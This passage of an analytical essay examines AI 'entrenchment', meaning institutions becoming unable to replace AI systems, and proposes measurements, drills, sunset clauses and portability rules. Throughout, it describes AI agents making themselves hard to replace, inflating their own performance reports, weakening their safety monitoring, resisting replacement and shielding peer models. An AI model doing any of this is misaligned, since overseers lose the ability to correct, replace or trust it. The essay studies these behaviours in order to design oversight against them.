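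The courts never required the Pentagon to keep Claude. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against interfering with the supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A separate ruling let other government agencies keep using Claude, according to MeriTalk. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that in August, Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the wider penalties against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Anthropic petitioned the court again in October. Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive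 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

This is good evidence that AI systems are easy to replace. The military depended heavily on one model during a war and still replaced it in about seven months. But few companies have the Pentagon's budget or three leading developers eager to take over the work. Claude's role also made it easier to remove. Lauren Kahn described it as closer to a chatbot than to a free-roaming agent. The freight agent, by contrast, has spent three years writing the software that a successor would inherit.

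The Pentagon also didn't take any autonomy back from AI. It gave Claude's work to other models while its staff were using AI more. One official told Vincent that team members had to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. The episode doesn't test the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that a military couldn't risk giving up AI altogether.

The Pentagon wanted to stop using Claude once it recognized how dependent it had become, so that dependence didn't protect Claude. When an appeals court upheld the blacklisting of Anthropic, the majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A misaligned system that openly refused orders would cause the same alarm, but users would have much less reason to look for an alternative to one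 that did whatever they asked while quietly becoming harder to replace.

### Outages and bans

Outages and bans show what happens when people lose an AI system without warning. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that stock trading fell during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that some investors had come to rely on it. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared the work of more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly wrote more and better code.

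Programmers in 2023 mostly used chatbots to help with code they were writing themselves, so these findings are weak evidence about companies whose agents write nearly all their code. Outages are also too short to show whether people could take the work back. If the freight agent failed for two hours, the dispatchers could leave the trucks parked until it was working again. They would have to build schedules themselves only if it stayed down for days.

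### What follows a serious incident

A serious incident gives an institution a reason to take autonomy back only if the institution learns about it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government didn't learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning stricter regulation.

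For about three months, then, the government couldn't respond because it didn't know anything had happened. OpenAI knew of many other incidents. By mid-October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It still used agents for internal coding, including the ones that had weakened its safety monitoring.

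Anthropic lost its place on the Pentagon's networks within months because of a contract dispute, while a breach of a government portal led at first to plans for new rules. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and regulation may have more effect than removing one supplier. But the Pentagon had an order with a deadline and someone responsible for carrying it out, which a general plan to regulate AI does not provide.

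### Rules that say when to loosen

Utah has set out how one AI system can gain more autonomy. In a pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. Doctors then review the AI's decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and check a weekly sample after that, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026).

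These stages are much better than extending autonomy whenever the AI's results look good, and they limit the harm from early mistakes. But each stage reduces review, and the number of patients measures the AI's experience rather than its safety. If the AI made a harmful choice for 1% of patients, there would be a 37% chance of no harmful choices among the first 100. If doctors later checked only a sample of 20 prescriptions a week, they would find no harmful choice in 82% of weeks.

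A rule for withdrawing autonomy could be just as specific. It could, for example, require doctors to approve the AI's prescriptions in advance for the next 100 patients if reviewers found two harmful choices among any 50 prescriptions. The state would then need doctors with enough time to do this. That is easy for a small pilot in a field where doctors still treat patients every day. It would be much harder if the AI were writing most of the state's prescriptions and clinics had cut their staff to match.

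The freight company could adopt a similar rule before it lets the agent approve loads by itself. If more than a set number of customers complained in a month, dispatchers would go back to approving every load until complaints fell. Agreeing on the number in advance matters because the director would be under pressure to explain away each bad month once the agent was approving loads. The company would also have to count the complaints itself, since an agent that did the counting could influence whether it kept its autonomy.

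### Whether the systems are worth the risk

A simpler explanation for institutions' reluctance to take autonomy back is that AI systems are worth the risk, even to institutions that could stop using them. The military kept using Claude in Iran even after declaring it a danger to the supply chain, presumably because doing without it would have been worse. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, which didn't allow staff to build agents.

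One way to check is to ask whether an institution that knew the system's faults would adopt it today, with the same autonomy, if it could reverse the decision later without difficulty or expense. If so, the system is probably worth the risk to that institution. Widespread delegation could still be a bad outcome, because in the example of 100 carriers, each was right to delegate and all of them ended up worse off.

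A misaligned system benefits whether an institution keeps it by choice or because giving it up is too hard. In the earlier comparison with dispatchers, a misaligned agent could do up to $140,000 of damage a year and still be worth having. It could do a further $75,000 of damage before the company had reason to go back to human dispatchers.

If the company keeps an agent because it is useful, the agent has to remain useful, and the company can restrict its access without losing much. The agent has more freedom once the company depends on it too much to stop using it. The director may not notice this change, because she relies mainly on the agent's own reports to judge whether it still saves the company $140,000 a year.

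## Signs that entrenchment is under way

An organization can look for entrenchment before it tries to remove an AI system, but it needs measurements from at least two dates and something to compare them with. If the freight company learned today that it would take nine days to get trucks moving without its agent, it would know how much it depends on the agent, but not whether that dependence is growing or whether the agent caused it.

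### Inside an organization

Six quantities are worth tracking, and each can get worse for reasons that have nothing to do with misalignment.

| What to measure | Data needed | Baseline | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and cost to restore service without the system | Records of outages or rehearsals, kept separately for people and for a rival model | The same figures when the system arrived, and for other important software | The system does more work than it used to |
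| Share of critical work that a named person can explain | A list of critical tasks, and a test of the person responsible for each | The share for software that people wrote | Experienced staff have left, or the business has become more complicated |
| Incumbents kept despite a better and cheaper successor | Trial results, prices and the reasons for each decision | How long the organization keeps other outdated software | Moving costs more than it would save |
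| Share of evaluations that the evaluated system wrote or scored | The author and grader of every test and report | How much of their own work human contractors may grade | People can't read that much output |
| Permissions extended and permissions withdrawn | Access logs, with the name of whoever proposed each change | The record for new employees | The system has earned trust |
| Non-portable designs chosen when a portable one cost the same | A sample of design decisions, with an outsider's estimate for the alternative | The choices of a contractor or another model given the same task | The design had an advantage that the estimate missed |

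For the second measure, the company should test people instead of asking them how much they understand, since people who work with AI may not notice how much they have missed. The freight company could change one detail of a load, ask the responsible employee what the software will do with it, and then run the software to check the answer.

Most companies choose between an incumbent and a successor too rarely to calculate a meaningful rate for the third measure. A bank with 200 AI systems could, but the freight company has only one scheduling agent.

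Choosing non-portable designs is the most direct sign of self-entrenchment, because the AI system makes the choice itself and cost doesn't justify it. This sign also takes the most work to measure, since someone has to estimate the cost of a design that nobody built. A company could limit the work by having a contractor review 20 randomly chosen decisions a year.

### Two years at the freight company

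Suppose the freight company took measurements one year after its agent started work and again after three years. Each time, staff phoned the customers for 400 randomly chosen deliveries and asked whether the goods had arrived when they needed them. The company had a contractor estimate the cost of switching to another developer's agent, since rival sellers might have quoted a low figure to win its business.

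| Measure | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Loads a month | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| Deliveries on time, according to the agent | 92% | 97% |
| Deliveries on time, according to customers | 90% | 91% |
| Yearly price, compared with a new customer's | The same | $4,000 more |
| Cost of moving to another developer's agent | $8,000 | $20,000 |
| Time to restore scheduling with people | 2 days | 9 days |
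| Critical rules that a named person can explain | 45 of 50 | 40 of 80 |
| Permissions extended in the past year | 3 | 8 |
| Permissions withdrawn in the past year | 1 | 0 |

The growth in loads suggests that the agent is useful, if the company couldn't have handled so many without it. The service itself may not have improved. A sample of 400 deliveries has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the rise from 90% to 91% could be chance. The six-point gap between the agent's figure and the customers' figure is too large to be chance. The agent sets the promised delivery times, so it is the likely cause of the gap, unless customers have started to need their goods sooner.

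The extra $4,000 a year points to the seller. It is also close to the $5,000 a year that the seller could charge over four years because of the cost of moving.

The cost of moving away from the agent rose by $12,000. The contractor's price for moving to a different invoicing program rose by half, in line with the company's business. At that rate, the cost of moving away from the agent would have risen from $8,000 to $12,000, so $4,000 of the increase comes from the agent doing more work. Another $3,000 is the seller's new charge for exporting the agent's notes, which used to be free. The remaining $5,000 would pay for converting data formats that the agent invented in cases where the contractor thinks a standard table would have cost the same and worked as well. That $5,000 suggests that the agent's own choices made it harder to replace, though it doesn't show that the agent was trying to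 avoid replacement.

Restoring the service with people takes a week longer mainly because the company cut its dispatchers from eight to three. If the operations director made that cut because the agent had reported 97% of deliveries on time, the agent's reporting also contributed to the longer recovery, though no one can measure exactly how much.

The permissions are similarly hard to interpret. The agent proposed six of the eight extensions and supported each with its own on-time figure. If the director had relied on the customers' figure, she would have seen almost no improvement to reward, but she might have approved the extensions anyway to save the dispatchers' time.

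### When the system keeps the records

The freight company could get reassuring results from several of these measures if the agent supplied the data. Staff can explain 40 of the 80 critical rules, or 50%. If the agent drew up the list and left out 30 rules that nobody understands, the share would rise to 40 of 50, or 80%. The agent might leave them out simply because it didn't consider them critical.

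A count of permissions is also easy to distort. One permission to approve every load under $5,000 could matter more than ten minor ones, so the company should also record how much business each permission covers. The log may also list a permission as withdrawn when it wasn't, as Zhang and colleagues' experiments suggest, so somebody should check that the old access no longer works.

Any estimate of how hard it would be to move to another agent depends on a description of the current system. If the current agent writes that description, it can make the move look harder than it is by listing every exception, or leave the exceptions out and let the company discover them halfway through. If employees sign tests that the agent drafted, the recorded share of evaluations written by the agent will be too low. Gate times and customers' delivery records are safer evidence if the agent can't edit them.

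### What developers record about autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the nearest thing to a public record of the permissions people give AI agents. It examines how people use Claude Code, the company's coding agent. New users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%.

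Part of this increase has an innocent explanation. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, so users who change this setting can only loosen it. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before their 750th session, which would raise the figure among those who stayed. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often than newer users, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users were still monitoring the agent, but had moved from approving actions in advance to intervening when something went wrong.

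Interrupting an AI system stops one task but leaves its permission in place. The study doesn't count withdrawn permissions, so it can't show whether people who loosen their control ever tighten it again. A developer could find out from the same logs by tracking when each account's user grants or withdraws permissions.

The study also shows that a steady median can hide a change in the longest turns. The median turn stayed around 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the longest turns (the top one in a thousand) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. A company that tracked only its agent's typical decision could likewise miss a growing number of large ones.

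Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. We would expect both changes if the agent were becoming more useful. But Claude classified the study's data, and privacy constraints prevented the researchers from inspecting that data themselves, though they checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could.

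Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has the same weakness. It found that the share of conversations in which people delegate a complete task rose from 27% to 39% in 2025. For the January edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude about transcripts to add measures of how much autonomy people give it and how often it succeeds. The June edition is more promising as a check because Anthropic (2026) included the first results of a survey in which users describe the effects for themselves. It also tracks use by the hour, which could show how quickly people return after an outage, but not whether their work stopped or went to a rival in the meantime.

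Outsiders have to rely mostly on what developers choose to publish. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents.

| What the index looked for | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Lets users choose between models from different developers | 9 |
| Documents a way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Acts autonomously but documents no way to stop it | 4 |
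| Has no public information on testing by a third party | 23 |

On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. They didn't test the agents, so a documented stop button might not work, and some agents might have one that isn't documented. The index is a useful baseline for what customers can find out before they buy, but it doesn't show how hard any of these agents would be to remove after three years of use.

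### Across a market

A single company can't see whether other companies are becoming dependent on the same system. Four further signs would show up only in data from many companies.

| What to measure | Data needed | Baseline | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retirements delayed or reversed | Every announced shutdown date, and the actual one | Delays to other software | Customers need more time, or the old model does some things better |
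| Concentration of AI suppliers | Each firm's suppliers, and how much important work depends on each | Concentration in other business software | Buyers prefer the best products |
| Failures that strike many firms at once | Incident reports that name the model involved | The number to expect if firms failed independently | A power cut or a network fault |
| AI-written advocacy for keeping AI systems | Letters and posts, with evidence of who raised the subject | The AI-written share of letters about other products | People use AI to write most things |

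Model retirements are the easiest to track, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish lists of shutdown dates. Someone would have to save old copies of those lists, because a list that gives only the latest date doesn't show earlier postponements. Any count of postponements should also allow for how many people benefited, since a reprieve like GPT-4o's may cover only paying customers.

### What regulators know about suppliers

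Nearly all the agents in Staufer and colleagues' index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The best data on companies that buy AI come from finance, where regulators already worry about companies relying on the same suppliers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 76% of the financial companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's.

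Many companies use several models, and the figures don't show how much work each one does. If every bank named the same three suppliers but sent 90% of its work to one of them, each supplier would still account for a third of the reported relationships. Measuring dependence requires knowing what share of the important work each supplier handles.

European regulators have a better starting point because the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep registers of their contracts with technology suppliers. The EU's three financial supervisors used these registers to decide which suppliers were critical to the financial system (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2025), the criteria include how heavily the sector relies on a supplier and how easily firms could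 replace it. Someone looking for entrenchment would want to know the same things.

The supervisors named 19 suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. According to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026), officials said in early December 2026 that specialist AI developers would probably qualify in future, but gave no timetable. A bank may use a developer's model through another company's software, so its direct contracts can understate its dependence on that developer.

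*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2024) reported on a survey of firms by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority. The three largest suppliers made up 73% of the cloud providers that firms named and 44% of the model providers. In the 2026 survey, three suppliers accounted for 79% of cloud and computing relationships, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The categories differ slightly, so concentration may not have risen as much as the change from 73% to 79% suggests.

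In the 2026 survey, outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*. Only 24% of firms said they understood such third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances, 凤凰网 reports. The roughly 100 firms surveyed rated themselves, so their true understanding could be lower. Although 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, only 2% had given them a high degree of autonomy. Most of these firms can therefore still record how they work before their agents take over more decisions.

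Other countries collect less information. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) surveyed financial authorities in 19 jurisdictions and found their monitoring at an early stage. Many asked firms whether they used outside suppliers' AI, but only a few asked how important those systems were. Most reporting was voluntary, and definitions of AI varied, which makes countries hard to compare.

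### Failures and campaigns

If 100 firms each had a 1% chance of an AI failure on any given day, and the failures were independent, ten or more would fail together on fewer than one day in ten million. Even one such day would be strong evidence of a common cause. That cause might be a bad update from the seller or a broken network, neither of which involves a misaligned system. The failure would still show how many firms depend on the same seller or network, and their recovery times would show which firms had an alternative.

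Regulators can't yet calculate what share of technology failures involve AI. *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026) describes the first annual figures on technology failures under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), but the third parties in those figures could be any outside technology suppliers, not just AI companies. The Financial Stability Board found that authorities have trouble identifying AI-related events in their general incident data, and that few collect data on whether AI makes firms act alike.

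Some failures shared by many institutions would not look like outages. European Central Bank research found that institutions can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). If a shared model made them all slightly too willing to approve certain loans, no bank would report an incident, and each would look normal beside the others. Regulators could check for this by giving many banks' systems the same fictional loan applications and comparing the mistakes.

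AI-written advocacy is the hardest of these signs to measure. Suppose AI wrote 60% of the letters asking a developer to keep an old model and 50% of the letters asking the same company for refunds. With the refund letters as a baseline, only the ten-point difference would need explaining, and heavier chatbot use among the campaigners could account for it. As with GPT-4o, only users' private conversations with the model could show whether it had started the campaign.

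## Keeping AI systems replaceable

An organization can replace an AI system only if what it needs to continue the work exists outside that system. In November 2008, vote-counting software in Humboldt County, California, deleted 197 mail ballots from one precinct, and its audit log had no record of them. *The Reversal Gap* (Zinner, 2026) recounts how the county corrected the result because it still had the paper ballots. Volunteers spent 65 hours feeding all 60,000 ballots through an ordinary scanner and found 216 more than the county's system had.

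England had a fallback in August 2020, when its exam regulator used a statistical model to set grades and nearly 40% came out lower than the schools' own assessments. The regulator still had those assessments on file, so ministers could switch to them within four days. Michigan had no comparable fallback for its unemployment fraud software, which accused people without human involvement for 22 months. Auditors reviewed about 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. The state restored human review for new cases in August 2015, but people it had already accused still had debts and fraud records.

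None of this software was an AI agent, and England's fallback was flawed too, because schools had graded generously. But Michigan could stop making automatic decisions and still be unable to undo the earlier ones, because it had no other decisions to replace them with.

### Portable records

To hand its agent's work to another system, the freight company would need the agent's notes, its standing instructions, a set of test cases, and the reasons for past decisions. The reasons are the easiest to lose. Zinner (2026), in *Owned AI*, imagines a company whose contract with an AI supplier ends. The software team can still trace its reasoning through its code repository. The policy team has all its finished documents but can't explain them, because the explanations were in conversations with the AI.

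For the freight company, portability could mean a plain table that lists every scheduling rule with its date, its reason and the person who approved it. Keeping the table takes staff time, and it may hold less detail than the agent's own notes, a loss that meant two more late deliveries a month in the earlier example. But a rival model can use the table almost as well as the agent can, so the agent loses most of the advantage that an entrenched manager gets from building things only he can run. The table doesn't help dispatchers who have forgotten how to build a schedule.

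The EU Data Act gives cloud customers a legal right to switch suppliers. Suppliers have had to help them switch since September 12, 2025, and from January 12, 2027 they can't charge for it, even for moving the data out (cloudmagazin, 2026). The act covers software that customers rent over the internet (RPC, *The EU Data Act is live*), so it probably covers most rented AI agents. Contracts must give customers at least 30 days after the transition to retrieve their data, and the old supplier must then erase it (Hannes Snellman).

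If the freight company were in the EU, the ban on charges would save it the $3,000 its seller wants for exporting the agent's notes. Switching to another developer's agent would then cost $17,000 instead of $20,000, so the most the seller could overcharge, spread over four years, would fall from $5,000 a year to $4,250.

The rest of the cost of switching would remain. The old supplier doesn't have to rebuild the service at the new one, according to Faegre Drinker's *The EU Data Act*. Taylor Wessing, another law firm, thinks most suppliers don't even have to ensure that the exported data works there. A supplier could hand over three years of notes in the agent's private shorthand and still comply. DLA Piper (2025) points out that the supplier could also charge a penalty for ending the contract early if it had disclosed the penalty beforehand.

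The act therefore works much better against ordinary vendor lock-in, where the seller is holding something back, than against self-entrenchment. Under the erasure rule, a customer who forgets to copy something may lose it for good, so the freight company should practise exporting its data long before it wants to leave.

### Exit plans

DORA, the law that makes EU banks register their technology suppliers, also requires them to have exit strategies for leaving suppliers whose services support critical or important functions. Those strategies must allow for the supplier failing, the service getting worse, or the contract ending, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) has a separate plan for each contract and a log of every test. RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms* relays a warning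 from the company Copla that a bank can have the right to terminate a contract and still be stuck in practice, though many banks think that right is enough.

An exit plan takes mostly staff time and, like the Data Act, mainly addresses lock-in. It works only if somebody notices a reason to leave. A bank would use the plan if its supplier went bankrupt, but would have no prompt to use it if a misaligned agent had excellent reports. A bank worried about this could add a trigger based on figures that the AI system can't influence.

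US federal guidance deals with that problem more directly. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, directs agencies to run independent evaluations on their own data, which the supplier shouldn't be able to see. Contracts must also protect against lock-in, for example through portable data and models, or rights to code that the supplier writes for the agency. Where practicable, agencies should decide in advance what would make them stop using a system. The memo exempts national security systems, so it would not have prevented the Pentagon's dependence on Claude for classified work.

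The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, has proposed a standard contract clause with similar aims. A March 2026 draft required open data formats to prevent lock-in, according to the legal alert *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*. The June 17 version would require contractors to give 30 days' notice of material changes, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). An agency could use that time to test the changed system on its hidden data.

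### Authority that lapses

Under a sunset clause, a permission ends on a fixed date unless someone other than the AI system renews it. The freight company's operations director currently has to justify removing a permission, and in the agent's third year she removed none. A sunset clause would require her to justify keeping it instead. This addresses the problem raised by the selection view, that systems survive partly because removing them takes effort and leaving them alone doesn't.

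Suppose the agent has a dozen permissions and each lasts six months. The company would do 24 reviews a year, which would take about nine working days at three hours each. The director would also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, because many of the models that Migliarini and colleagues tested gave biased advice about their own replacement.

Sunset clauses don't work if letting a permission lapse would be too disruptive. If the trucks would stop without it, the director will renew it every time. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and then renewed them repeatedly, although three lapsed in March 2020. The freight company would do better to put expiry dates on individual permissions, each covering work a dispatcher could take over, than on the agent as a whole.

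An expiry date can also end a safeguard. Mondaq's *In bid to ban woke AI White House imposes transparency requirements* reports that the budget office's guidance on buying language models expires on December 11, 2027. The guidance makes agencies ask suppliers how they trained and tested their models, and that requirement will lapse if officials do nothing. A company that wants caution to be the default should set an expiry date for the AI system's authority but not for the checks on it.

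A short horizon might also discourage an agent from making its users rely on it more, since in Oberman's example this benefited the agent only in longer sessions. But an agent that learned to expect renewals might try harder to please the director as each renewal date approached.

### Second suppliers

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because a different company may be ahead every month. Decades ago, IBM likewise wanted a second manufacturer for the Intel processors in its personal computers, and AMD became one. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (1988), Farrell and Gallini show that even a monopolist can gain by inviting in a competitor, because customers who must invest before they buy will otherwise fear being overcharged later.

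AMD's chips ran the same software as Intel's, but two AI agents may interpret the same instructions differently. The freight company would have to keep its records and tools working with both. Suppose a second agent costs $12,000 a year, handles scheduling for one region, and cuts the cost of switching away from the first seller from $20,000 to $8,000. The first seller could then overcharge by at most $2,000 a year instead of $5,000. Counting only that $3,000 saving, the company would lose $9,000 a year on the second agent. It would break even if having the second agent gave it a 45% chance each year of exposing a hidden fault that would otherwise cost $20,000.

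A second supplier also protects customers against losing access to the first. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted foreign use of some of Anthropic's models, and the company cut off access broadly instead of sorting out which users were eligible, according to Reza, who writes a newsletter on AI adoption. A customer with a second supplier could have kept working, unless the restriction covered both. But the customer would need to have already used the second system for real work, and Demirer and colleagues found that most firms with several models concentrated over 90% of their use in one.

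Having a second AI supplier protects a company well against vendor lock-in, but only partly against an agent that makes itself hard to replace, as an entrenched manager does. The company remains just as dependent on AI in general.

### Switching drills

In a switching drill, an organization removes an AI system and continues the work with a substitute or with people. Aviation has long relied on regular practice. US airline pilots can't serve unless they have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days. In 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration also urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their ability to recover from trouble.

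Practice has to cover judgment as well as technique. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognizing failed instruments. Similarly, a dispatcher may remember how to assign a truck but no longer notice that a plan will fail. Drills should therefore include snowstorms and breakdowns as well as routine loads.

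Software companies deliberately break their own systems. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, described in *The Netflix Simian Army* (2011), shuts down the company's servers at random during working hours, when engineers are there to respond. Because any server could go down, engineers have a reason to build software that keeps working without it. Drills that shut down AI agents could give the people who supervise them a similar reason to insist that the agents' work be something others can take over.

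That would weaken the selection for agents that are hard to remove. In the earlier example of 2,000 companies, tangled agents grew from half of all agents to 88% in two years. If a drill at the end of each year led companies to untangle half of their remaining tangled agents, the share after two years would be 31%.

How often to hold drills depends on how fast people lose the ability to take over. Over two years, the time the freight company needs to restore scheduling with people grew from two days to nine. At that rate, it could grow unnoticed by three and a half days between yearly drills, but by less than a day between quarterly ones.

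Drills should cover work that routine checks leave out. California's mandatory audit could not have caught Humboldt County's error, because it covered only ballots cast at polling places and the missing ballots had come by mail. The freight company could start with one region for one day, but it would also need occasional longer drills, since dispatchers can get through a short one by postponing the difficult loads.

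The company should set the pass mark beforehand, so that nobody can lower it to suit the result. For example, the company might require trucks to leave within two hours and customers to report that at least 87% of their goods arrived on time. A drill with 200 deliveries has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so it can show whether the work continues but not whether the substitute is slightly worse than the agent.

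Some organizations have begun testing themselves in this way. Future Shock, the newsletter and research site that published *Owned AI*, used eighty successor runs to study how well an institution's work carries over to a new AI. These were internal experiments, and an organization that tests itself may choose tasks it already documents well. The runs are also weak evidence about freight scheduling, where a successor must handle live trucks and customers as well as documents. Zinner doesn't present the approach as an adopted standard.

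### Drills that can detect self-entrenchment

Most drills would show only that an organization depends on its AI system. To find out whether the system's behavior caused the dependence, the freight company needs more than one substitute and something to compare the agent's work with. For example, it could run these four handovers (the results are invented).

| Who takes over | What they take over | Hours until the results pass |
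|---|---|---|
| A new copy of the agent's model | The scheduling system | 3 |
| Another developer's model | The scheduling system | 30 |
| Another developer's model | An equally complex program that a contractor built | 10 |
| Dispatchers | The scheduling system | 70 |

A company that tried only the new copy would conclude that it had no problem, because the copy can read the agent's shorthand. But the copy probably has the same faults as the agent. Another developer's model needs 20 more hours for the agent's system than for the contractor's program, which suggests that the way the agent built its system made the agent harder to replace. The dispatchers' 70 hours could be due mostly to lack of practice or to the amount of code.

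Neither the incumbent nor any AI system that has worked with it should judge the drill's results, because models in the peer-preservation experiments protected other models they had worked with. Customers can report when their goods arrived, and a contractor can check the schedules. The company should remove the incumbent's access during the drill and give the substitute a copy of the records made before anyone announced the drill.

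The company could then repeat the drill with a handover file that the agent prepared specially. If the substitute did worse with that file than with the ordinary records, the company would have good reason to look for missing or misleading entries in it.

### Giving the system less to lose

A developer can also try to make replacement less of a threat to the model, much as Shleifer and Vishny suggest generous severance pay for chief executives. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but did not commit to acting on them. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

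Storing old models' weights is cheap compared with keeping every model in service. Zhang and colleagues' workplace experiments offer some support for preserving the weights, since agents resisted less, on average, when they had less to lose. But preservation would probably do little to reassure an agent that wanted to keep its job scheduling trucks, because it couldn't do that job from storage. Preservation also addresses only the entrenched-manager view, because a system that makes itself hard to remove out of habit isn't responding to what it might lose.

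Mustafa Suleyman, who heads AI at Microsoft, has called protecting model welfare "very dangerous". He argues that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (2026). A result from de la Fuente and Conmy gives his argument some support. They trained a small model to value its own continued operation, and it then produced arguments for staying in service.

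His argument applies much more to what developers teach a model than to what they do with its weights. A developer can store the weights without training any model to care about survival. But storing them may still affect what models learn, because Anthropic's promise is public and later models' training text will probably mention it. A developer could test for this by training one version of a model with documents about the promise and one without, then comparing how each behaves when it faces replacement.

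### Expense, competition and sabotage

Portability helps competitors as well as the company that pays for it. If sellers expect customers to leave more easily, they will offer smaller discounts to attract them. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, customers pay the same total either way. A departing employee can also take a clear table of customers' gates and closing times to another carrier more easily than notes in a private shorthand. The freight company can limit who may copy the table, but someone still has to be able to read it.

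Careful firms may also lose business to careless ones. In the earlier example of 100 carriers, the only one that went back to checking every schedule did worse than all the others. Drills are a smaller burden than constant checking because the agent does the work on all other days. Even so, a carrier with thin margins may skip them. Rules like DORA reduce this problem by placing the same duty on every bank, and a regulator could require large carriers to have a tested fallback.

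A capable system could also make a drill fail. If the freight agent left an important rule out of its notes, the dispatchers would struggle, and the director might decide that she couldn't do without the agent. The company can reduce the agent's incentive to do this by deciding in advance that it gets no new permissions until it passes the drill. This restriction should apply only when the failure comes from something the agent wrote or built, so that a good agent isn't punished for the dispatchers' lack of practice.

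Such a rule wouldn't stop an agent that could alter the backups or interfere with the substitute. OpenAI's agents weakened their own monitoring during routine work, so the company should keep its backups where the agent's account can't reach them.

### A plan for the freight company

The freight company could first pay $5,000 to convert the agent's private data formats into standard tables, then follow a yearly routine.

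| How often | What happens | Who is responsible | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every night | A program copies the notes, rules, instructions and past loads to separate storage | A contractor | $1,000 |
| Every quarter | People schedule one region by hand for a day | The three dispatchers | $3,600 |
| Every six months | Each permission lapses unless the company renews it, using customers' delivery records | The operations director | $2,400 |
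| Every six months | Another developer's model takes over one region for a day | A contractor, who also judges the result | $6,000 |

The routine costs $13,000 a year, or about 9% of the $140,000 the company saves by using AI instead of dispatchers. It doesn't include a permanent second supplier, which would be hard to justify at this company's size. If money is short, the nightly copies and the dispatchers' drill should come first, because lost records and lost skills are the hardest to get back.

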